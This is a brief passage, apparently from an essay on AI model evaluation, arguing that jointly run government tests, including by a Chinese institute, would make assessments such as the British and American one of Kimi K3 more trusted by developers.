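The charge would be much weaker if governments paid for the tests and neither competitors nor the developers ran them. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came close to this, but both institutes belong to governments that compete with China. A Chinese developer would have more reason to trust the result if a Chinese institute had run the same tests alongside them.
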